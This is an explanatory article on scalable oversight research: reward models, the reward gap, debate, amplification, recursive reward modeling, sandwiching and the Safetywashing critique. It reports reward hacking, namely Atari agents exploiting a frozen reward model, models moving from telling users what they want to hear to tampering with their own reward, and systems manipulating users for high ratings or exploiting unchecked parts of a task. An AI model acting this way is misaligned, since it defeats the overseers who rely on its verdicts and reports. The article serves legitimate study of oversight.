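# Scalable oversight: improving the human judge or improving the model

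## Two things one can improve: a model's answers and a judge's verdicts

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to keep the supervision of AI systems accurate once those systems outperform their supervisors at the task. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, depend on verdicts about the models' answers, for example whether a summary is faithful or a program works. The judge that gives these verdicts can be a person, a second AI system, or a person working with one.

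A developer who wants fewer wrong answers to be accepted can improve the model so that more of its answers are right. The developer can also improve the judge without changing the model, for instance by giving a human judge an AI assistant that looks up evidence or points out flaws. Scalable oversight mainly aims to improve the judge. Many researchers think the two aims need different methods. Others think the distinction is weak, or that the effort put into helping the judge would be better used elsewhere.

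### From verdict to training signal

The best-known way to train a model on people's verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, people compare answers and pick the ones they prefer, and the developer trains another network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

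The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula from statistics. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead for A gives it about an 88% chance. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. No step checks the answers against the truth, so the reward model learns what people approved of and trains the language model to produce it.

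Developers use comparisons because people can rate an answer more easily, quickly and cheaply than they can write one, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper also describes how raters' habits affect the result. Reward models tend to favour longer answers over better ones. This may be because raters like informative answers, which happen to be long, or because tired raters use length as a shortcut. Either way, the language model learns to write long answers.

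In mathematics and programming, developers now add a second method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. These programs can still give mistaken verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently.

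Human judges also make the more worrying kind of error, false acceptance, which means approving a wrong answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critics, AI assistants that point out flaws in an answer. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

Developers can use verdicts to train a model, to evaluate how good it is, and to flag bad output after release, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At that last stage, the judge is often just a person deciding whether to accept one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this situation from producing training signals. Accepting a wrong answer does more damage in training than in use, because it rewards the model for that answer and makes others like it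 more likely, instead of letting just one through.

### The two quantities and the reward gap

It helps to measure the model and the judge separately. The model's measure is the share of its answers that are right. The judge needs two measures: the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge accepts.

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the judge approves every answer. The judge is correct 70% of the time, but the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

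What matters for training is the difference between the judge's two numbers. Count an acceptance as a reward of 1 and a rejection as 0. The average reward for a right answer then equals the first acceptance rate, and the average reward for a wrong answer equals the second. Subtracting one from the other gives the reward gap:

reward gap = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

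A perfect judge has a gap of 1, and a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a gap of 0, no matter how generous or strict they are. A judge who accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative gap. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J.

If the model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, a judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones will accept 740 answers, 560 right and 180 wrong. The developer could replace the model with one that gets 800 right and keep the judge, or keep the model and find a judge who accepts only 20% of wrong answers.

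| | Right answers | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong share of accepted | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, first judge | 700 | 560 | 180 | 24.3% (180 of 740) | 0.2 |
| Better model, first judge | 800 | 640 | 120 | 15.8% (120 of 760) | 0.2 |
| First model, better judge | 700 | 560 | 60 | 9.7% (60 of 620) | 0.6 |

Both changes reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The better judge reduces it more here, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example. With the first judge, a model that gave 875 right answers would bring the share down to the same 9.7%. Someone who only wants good output can therefore improve either the model or the judge.

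Improving the model does not change the reward gap in the last column, because the gap depends only on the judge. With the first judge, a right answer receives an average reward only 0.2 higher than a wrong one, whether the model gets 700 right or 875. Only the better judge improves the signal the model will learn from next.

Evaluation has the same problem. The first judge accepts 740 answers from the first model and 760 from the better model, so a real improvement of ten percentage points shows up as two. The better judge would accept 620 and 680, so the same improvement would show up as six. In general, the measured difference between two models is the real difference multiplied by the reward gap.

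How much the gap matters for learning is a question with a partly mathematical answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to one question, each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way to answer, p changes during training as

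dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Since everything else on the right is positive, the sign of J settles the direction. With a positive gap wrong answers die out, at zero the model learns nothing, and below zero training makes it worse. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python and corrupted its rewards on purpose, learning turned into unlearning at the predicted point.

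A small positive gap mostly slows training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a gap of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. By the same rule, training with the first judge in the example would take roughly three times as many steps as training with the better one. If p equals 1, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and no judge can improve the model because it never produces a right answer to reward.

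The reward gap is an incomplete summary. It treats the judge's errors as random, but Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger do far more harm than their frequency suggests. It also treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable, although false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections at the same gap. The difference matters even more to a person deciding whether to use an answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, a gap of about 0.50. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, had a similar gap of 0.59, but it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. It was tested on other sets, whose wrong answers were artificial. If both judged the first model's 1,000 answers at those rates, the lenient judge would pass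 687, of which about 101 (14.7%) would be wrong. The strict one would pass 432, of which 6 (1.4%) would be wrong, and would reject 274 right answers.

The worked example makes a more serious simplification by holding the acceptance rates fixed while the model changes. A better model may well make mistakes that are harder to see. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the better model's 200 wrong answers instead of 60%. Then 160 of 800 accepted answers are wrong. That is 20%, which is still better for users than 24.3%, but the reward gap has fallen to zero, so the judge's verdicts no longer provide a training signal. Experiments are needed to tell whether real judges get worse at spotting errors in this way, and Gupta and Joshi do report that errors shift as models improve.

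### What "scalable oversight" has meant

The term "scalable oversight" originally had a more modest meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and used the term for the problem of objectives that take too much effort to check often. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer uses substitutes that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well by that measure.

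The remedies for scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are mostly ways to make a small number of careful checks go further. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, for example, a robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and has to work out which easily observed signals predict that reward, and when. The paper suggests a first experiment that shows the reward on a random 10% of attempts in simple control tasks. These remedies all assume that users who spend hours on a careful inspection reach the right verdict, but don't have time to inspect every attempt that way.

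Researchers dropped that assumption as they turned their attention to systems more capable than their supervisors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses both the old and new meanings. It begins with designers' limited resources for monitoring, then argues that with artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety, since people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) framed the problem as giving feedback on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. Later papers most readily quote the definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.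 In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, the DeepMind researcher Bridgers (2024) similarly says that standard alignment work assumes people can more or less evaluate what a model does, while scalable oversight looks ahead to models for which they can't.

More hours would solve the 2016 version of the problem but might not solve the 2022 version, because the judge may lack the knowledge to use them. The older sense remained in use. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) still refers to supervising models with limited resources and bandwidth, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, cites both the cost of frequent checks and the difficulty of the material.

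Google DeepMind's safety team dislikes the word "scalable" because its work, unlike monitoring, need not involve large numbers of situations. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, call the work amplified oversight instead. They want oversight of any single situation to come as close as possible to that of a human who completely understands why the AI system produced its output. The team's later safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, adds that this imagined human also has unlimited ability to reflect. Its example is a single contract of several thousand pages. A lawyer would need a very long time to check it, but a second AI system could point to a few flawed lines that the lawyer could judge quickly.

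The new name rightly leaves the question of volume open. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) deals with the code and experiments that AI systems now produce in bulk, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to that much material.

Definitions also differ on who does the supervising. McAleese and colleagues define the field as training models that help humans evaluate output correctly. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describes a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, which need not involve a human. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the weak evaluator to be a human or something else.

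The most important disagreement here is whether "scalable oversight" covers only improving the judge. The DeepMind plan treats accepting a flawed training signal and hoping that a strong model will generalize well from it as a way to avoid having to improve oversight, while other writers count the same approach as scalable oversight. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) goes further and applies the term to a method in which a weak model comments on a strong model's answers to improve them. The paper presents this as an alternative to using the weak model as a judge, and it reports the strong model's own performance. *Safetywashing* (2024) gives the broadest reading, in which the field studies how to get superhuman AI systems to do what we want, but includes it in a list of intuitive arguments that the paper calls dubious.

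Few people who work on improving the judge would say that their work leaves the model unchanged. Accurate verdicts make better feedback, and better feedback can improve the model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces this point back to work from 2018. Bowman and colleagues, who tested whether people could answer hard questions with an unreliable AI assistant, write that the field's techniques aim to improve a model's capability "and, especially, its alignment". By alignment they mean the model's ability to apply its capability to goals people choose.

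Their definition of "capable" makes the boundary even harder to draw. They call a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as a little extra training, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable in that sense but performs poorly when simply asked. For example, a model might have absorbed sound medical research along with a lot of nonsense, and give bad advice by default. Getting it to give the sound advice counts as progress in alignment under their definitions. But the number of right answers, the first of the two quantities, would also rise, so someone counting them might reasonably say that the model had become more capable.

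## The case for working on the judge

Training can reward sound medical advice only if a judge can tell it from nonsense. Bowman and colleagues ask whether people with no medical training could get a model to give only appropriate advice without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Many researchers in scalable oversight expect AI developers to end up in that position on more and more subjects, and think the judge will then limit progress more than the model does. They include Samuel Bowman, Rohin Shah's safety team at Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who put forward the field's main proposals in 2018.

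### Why the judge would be the bottleneck

Proponents of working on the judge argue that training rewards whatever the judge approves, and that a more capable model has more ways to win approval without being right. More capability therefore doesn't repair a bad training signal, and can make its flaws more harmful. Since companies will make models more capable anyway, proponents conclude that an extra researcher does more good by working on the judge.

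*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides training into learning what to achieve, from people's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning. Getting better at the second does not correct a mistake in the first. The paper reproduces a result from Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game plummeted.

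The researchers could see the failure because Atari games keep a score, which most useful tasks don't have. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction, which may be a good stand-in for long-term benefit to society until a system tries to maximize it. The system might then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* describes the same risk for chatbots, whose answers may come to look good while containing systematic flaws that exploit human biases.

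The Atari result only suggests what a more capable model would do, because it shows what happens when one agent trains for longer against a fixed reward model. Leike and colleagues also list cases in which agents learned well from a learned reward, and they recommend continuing to collect feedback during training so that people can close loopholes as the agent finds them. This works only while people can recognize the loopholes.

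In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes the problem with a graph. As AI progresses, models take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a person rating a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It also reports that by 2025, AI systems had recently begun to give answers to difficult science questions that even experts found hard to assess.

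A bad training signal may also do damage beyond the task at hand. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues. In it, models that had learned simple ways to exploit a training signal, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, went on to more serious ones, including tampering with their own reward. But Leike and colleagues grant that a more capable system may behave better because it is better at avoiding unsafe situations. Capability may therefore help or hurt overall, but the judge can't use it to determine which answers are right.

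The last step in the argument is that safety researchers should work where effort is scarce. Leike and colleagues list as an advantage of their approach that developers can plug in a more capable agent whenever someone builds one. On this view, ordinary AI development supplies the capability, so safety researchers should supply the training signal. The weak point is that companies also have reasons to want better judges. Christiano and colleagues' first reason for seeking training signals on harder tasks is that AI systems could then perform new tasks.

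### Three proposals from 2018

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where their training signal can come from. A program can determine who won a game, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. Neither can easily judge whether a city's transit system is well designed. Three proposals from 2018 address this last kind of task, and all three use AI systems to help the human supervisor.

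#### Judged debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind.

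The debaters follow a single line of argument, so the judge never hears a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, how that line ends is evidence about all the arguments they left out. Irving and colleagues make this precise for idealized players with an analogy to complexity theory. Following a single line also explains why Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii halfway through, since she would be admitting that Bali had beaten Alaska.

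*AI Safety via Debate* rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The trained model can answer without a debate, because the debate's purpose was to produce the training signal. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presents a later version in which the judge and the debaters learn from different signals. The judge trains on questions with known answers and learns from whether its verdicts were correct, while the debaters learn from how confident the judge is in their side.

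Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The same judge chose the honest player's digit on 88.9% of images, even though the honest player had to beat all nine possible wrong digits. When the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure was 74.4%.

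The judge stayed fixed, so the gain came from the choice of pixels and the rules of the game. Still, the players couldn't lie about a pixel, as they could in a real debate, which uses words. Irving and colleagues worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear. They also wonder how anyone could judge a dispute over one lemma in a proof that is thousands of pages long and uses unfamiliar mathematics.

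#### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues' example of a hard question is how to choose between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained to imitate people's judgments might choose badly because the people might, and if the model were trained on real outcomes instead, each new data point would take ten years to collect.

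Instead, the person breaks the question into smaller ones, asking which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model answer these questions, which the person can split further, for instance by asking which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. The person then combines the answers and makes the value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. Finally, the model is trained to give this joint answer directly.

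At the start, the model answers randomly and the person does all the work. Once the model can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer. The team doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues say the model still has something to learn from even if ten copies working together do only "10% better" than one.

In this form, the team produces a better answer for the model to imitate, and nobody judges the model's own answer. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead train the model to maximize a reward learned from the team, which would make the team a judge.

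The experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split up the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can break up real-world questions this way.

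#### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed training models on easier evaluation tasks so that the models can help people evaluate harder ones. Suppose a developer wants a model that writes fantasy novels. Judging each attempt would mean reading a whole book, so the developer first trains an assistant to summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves, so they can judge the assistant's work. With its help, they can then judge novels, and the developer can use their judgments to train the novel-writing model.

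The process can repeat, with each new model helping people evaluate the next. But people must check every aspect of the task, because the next model may do anything with an aspect nobody checks. Errors may also grow as they pass from one model to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether developers can prevent this. In the later talk, Leike adds that a model may be better than its trainers at identifying which tasks they can check, and may act without constraint on the rest.

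### The premise they share

All three proposals assume that a person who can't judge an answer unaided can judge the help they get with evaluating it. The vacationer needs to know how long a passport takes, and the novel's reader needs to know whether a plot summary is good. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* states the assumption directly and gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find.

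RLHF assumes only that people can judge an answer more easily than they can produce one. But if the answer is too hard to judge, people need help judging it, and they must be able to evaluate that help correctly.

The earlier example shows how much a critic's value depends on the judge's ability to tell sound objections from bogus ones. The first judge in that example accepted 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a reward gap of 0.2. Now add a critic that objects to every answer. Suppose the judge rejects an answer if the objection is convincing and otherwise keeps the original verdict. If objections convince the judge half the time when the answer is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right, the judge accepts 76% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the gap rises to 0.46. But if the judge can't tell sound objections from bogus ones, and is convinced half the time either way,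 the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The gap is then 0.1, which is worse than with no critic.

The researchers themselves give cases where the premise fails. According to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a question about how to solve climate change may lead to complex economic questions, which call for predictions about the effects of climate change, so breaking up the question has not made it simpler. A misleading critique of a good answer may also look just like a good critique of a bad one. And a model may be unable to put its reasons into words. The DeepMind plan mentions actions based on statistical patterns in a large dataset, which no debater could explain to a judge.

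### What the case demands of an experiment

A researcher who wants to improve the judge has to design experiments differently from one who wants better answers. Kenton and colleagues, who had language models debate in front of a model acting as judge, study debate for oversight, "rather than as a self-improvement, or inference-time improvement technique". In multi-agent debate, where models exchange answers to improve them, the participants can all be equally capable. Oversight experiments need a judge weaker than the debaters, because an equally capable judge may be able to work out the answer alone.

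One way to arrange this is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the model to do the task as well as they can, and the experts only check the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. In each task, one of the five participants did much better without help than the other four (89% against 49% on the stories) and also did better than the model. The researchers left these two people out of the results because they couldn't represent someone supervising a more capable system.

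Researchers can also hide information from the judge, as in the digit experiment, or use a weaker language model as the judge. Both methods have drawbacks, according to the DeepMind plan. Hiding a text creates only a gap in knowledge between the judge and the model, but future models may also reason and persuade better than people do. A weaker model may be unable to follow the arguments at all.

The main result should be the judge's accuracy. A debater may know the right answer from the start, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the judge can recognize that answer.

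A judge's accuracy can still be misleading, as it was for the judge who approved all 1,000 answers. If the assistant is usually right, a judge can score well by always agreeing with it. Some of the assistants should therefore argue for wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues add that even a normally helpful model is likely to mislead people skilfully when it does this, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

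In consultancy, the experimenter gives a single AI system, the consultant, either the right or the wrong answer to argue for, with equal probability. The judge can ask it questions but hears no opponent. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time. Michael (2024) writes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that consultancy stands in for RLHF and that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced it as a baseline. Kenton and colleagues describe it more exactly as a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

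Debate may beat consultancy because the opponent exposes lies, but it may also do so because a debate judge always hears someone argue for the right answer, while a consultancy judge hears it only half the time. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Experiments also need to include the judge working alone, to show whether the help makes the judge more accurate. In their tests, debate beat consultancy on every task but clearly beat the unaided judge only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

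Asking judges how confident they are, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did, is also useful because some debates will be too confusing to settle. A judge can then say "50%" and reward neither side, instead of being confidently wrong and rewarding the debater who lied.

All of these tests need questions with known answers, which are scarce for the hardest tasks. Leike's talk describes a test that works without them. Researchers take a model's answer to a real question and have a person or an AI system add a subtle flaw. They show evaluators either the original or the altered version at random, and compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without help. The researchers know what they changed, even if nobody knows the ideal answer. An audience member objected that evaluators might detect signs of the alteration instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that avoiding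 this could be difficult.

### The cost of human time

People also still lack the time to carefully check answers they are able to judge, which was the 2016 version of the problem. Suppose a model makes 100,000 changes to a company's software and a reviewer needs two hours to check each one properly. That would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. If the company can pay for 10,000 hours, reviewers can spend an average of six minutes on each change.

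The accuracy of a six-minute verdict is then what matters. A critic that points to a suspicious line is useful even if the reviewer would have found it within two hours. Getting more accuracy from each hour of human time is a reason to work on the judge even if models never outdo their supervisors.

The DeepMind plan expects human oversight to stay too expensive to cover every action during training, and even more so once a model is in use. It says that careful checks on a limited number of actions will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. It proposes having cheaper AI judges look at everything and refer doubtful cases to human oversight. Irving and colleagues likewise suggest using a reward model, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. Both approaches still depend on the human verdicts being right, since the AI judges and the reward model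 learn from them.

How much time a developer can spend on each verdict depends on how many verdicts training needs. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers could spend hours on each one, and saving minutes would matter less. Speed would still matter when an AI agent has to wait for approval before acting.

Experiments that test this version of the case have to measure time as well as accuracy. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reports little speed-up from its critique models on a summarization task that took people at most about ten minutes. The paper predicts that assistance will be most valuable on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate.

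## The case that this is capabilities research

A company can use better verdicts to train a more capable model. Critics conclude that improving the judge is ordinary capabilities research, and that safety researchers have no special reason to do it.

Some of the field's own language supports this reading. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike asks how developers can fully elicit a model's capabilities on fuzzy tasks that have no single correct answer. He presents scalable oversight as one of two broad ways to do this.

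### What *Safetywashing* measured

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities tried to settle such questions with data in *Safetywashing*, published in 2024. The title is their word for passing off gains in capability as progress in safety. They distrust verbal arguments about what counts as safety research, so they use benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models. They check whether ranking models by their scores on a safety benchmark gives the same order as ranking them by general capability.

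To measure general capability, they put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The benchmarks included school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), medical exam questions (MedQA) and a broad test of knowledge (MMLU). The researchers rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, then

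capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on the safety benchmark, the correlation is 80%. The researchers also calculated each benchmark's correlation with the amount of computation used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models.

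Two benchmarks, GPQA and QuALITY, represented scalable oversight. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Its creators hoped it would make realistic oversight experiments possible. QuALITY consists of questions about long passages. The table compares them with some of the other benchmarks. A higher score always means a safer model, so the negative figure for sycophancy means that more capable models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer.

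| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
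| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user | −66.8% | −66.8% |

These correlations are high. The 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, but a fairer comparison is how closely each one tracked the combined score. That score explains 70.8% of the variance in the benchmarks, which implies a typical correlation of about 84%. GPQA is therefore slightly below an ordinary capability benchmark and QuALITY slightly above one. The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues overlaps further with capabilities research, because it used questions from QuALITY and from MMLU, which is one of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate the capabilities score.

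*Safetywashing* concludes that many methods developed for scalable oversight "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement" and that their real focus is better question answering. It adds that researchers increasingly use the term "scalable oversight" for feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for work that improves performance in mathematics.

The paper bases its practical advice on these correlations. If a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, ordinary AI development will deliver it, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse, such as sycophancy. The paper also makes the case verbally, while expressing distrust of such arguments on either side. Once models outperform the workers who label their answers, every developer will need superhuman feedback to keep improving them. Scalable oversight would then be "late-stage"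 capabilities work that safety researchers started early.

### Keeping the model the same

All of these correlations compare models that answered the questions alone, without a judge. They therefore show that more capable models in 2024 got more GPQA and QuALITY questions right, which advocates of scalable oversight never denied.

Oversight researchers use the same questions to measure how much a judge's accuracy improves with help. Methods that help human raters verify a model's output, like those Jain and colleagues study, can succeed or fail without any change in the model's own score.

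*Safetywashing* itself contains an example of a number that means different things in the two settings. The Brier score compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p. The paper's formula then reduces to

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The squared term is the error in the model's confidence, and the rest depends only on its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence scores 0.24, even though its confidence is just as well calibrated. Across chat models, Brier score performance had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But if the weaker model reports 80% confidence, it scores 0.28, and a technique that corrects its confidence lowers the score to 0.24. The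 paper grants that the Brier score may isolate the quality of a model's confidence when researchers compare techniques on one model. By the same reasoning, accuracy on GPQA can measure how much a technique helps a judge, as long as nothing else changes.

The paper argues that researchers won't stick to such rules. Early work on whether image classifiers can cope with corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. Once a benchmark becomes popular, improving the score with a more capable model is too tempting. The paper therefore favors benchmarks that control for capability by design. The worry is reasonable, but the paper also reports that researchers who study how models detect unfamiliar inputs commonly hold the model constant. And a prediction that researchers will misuse a benchmark doesn't show that existing oversight methods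 are repackaged capability gains.

A more serious difficulty is that a more capable judge or assistant can improve the results even if the oversight method is no better. A more capable critic, for example, will probably find more errors. If researchers replace last year's critic with this year's and the reward gap rises from 0.2 to 0.46, they may report progress in oversight when the gain came from the new critic's greater capability.

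To test the claim in *Safetywashing*, researchers would have to keep the model, the judge and the assistant the same and change only the procedure, for instance from consultancy to debate, to see whether the verdicts improve. They would then have to train copies of one model on the verdicts from each procedure, and compare the copies' gains on capability benchmarks with their gains on a safety property such as resistance to sycophancy. Researchers can't predict the outcome of either experiment from correlations across 26 different models.

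The objection is stronger when a study's main result is a model's own accuracy. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and test whether the strong model outperforms its supervisor. Under a forum post about *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a commenter asked how this was alignment work, given that "All you seem to measure is capabilities."

### Opening up tasks that people cannot judge

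A method that improves only the judge still allows developers to train models for new tasks. David Krueger, who wrote the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling with Leike and others, raised this problem in a January 2023 forum post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. Researchers in the field often use the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions would be too complex for people to evaluate. Krueger thinks researchers should not try to build one. He thinks they should make AI systems reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge by themselves or with conventional tools, and seek broad agreement not to attempt anything more ambitious. For someone with that goal, he writes, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research".

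Krueger sees a use for AI-assisted judging on the simpler tasks. Developers could have people judge a system with and without AI help, and release it only if it is found safe both times. If each process wrongly cleared one unsafe system in five and their mistakes were independent, the two together would clear only one in 25. In practice the same kinds of people would judge both times, so their mistakes would overlap and the gain would be smaller. In a note added to the post, Krueger says the main concern, ahead of capability, is that the argument for safety becomes circular if it relies on an assistant that nobody has shown to be safe.

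In a comment on the post, Dan H of the Center for AI Safety argued that safety researchers need not do this work because companies will. As models become more competent, he said, anyone who wants to maximize profit will make superhuman training techniques a top priority. He thought safety researchers should therefore choose topics with fewer side effects. He would make an exception for superhuman supervision of specific human values, such as judgments about wellbeing.

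This reverses the argument from scarcity. Leike and colleagues expected ordinary AI development to supply the capability and left the training signal to safety researchers, but Dan H expects ordinary development to supply both. His prediction also weakens Krueger's objection. If companies will soon do the work anyway, a safety researcher who does it first brings the new capabilities forward only slightly. If companies would neglect it for years, the researcher speeds up capabilities more, but also gives the world good judges it would otherwise lack. Krueger accepts that "someone else will" can justify the work, but urges extreme caution, because at certain tipping points one person's choice can greatly affect what the field considers acceptable.

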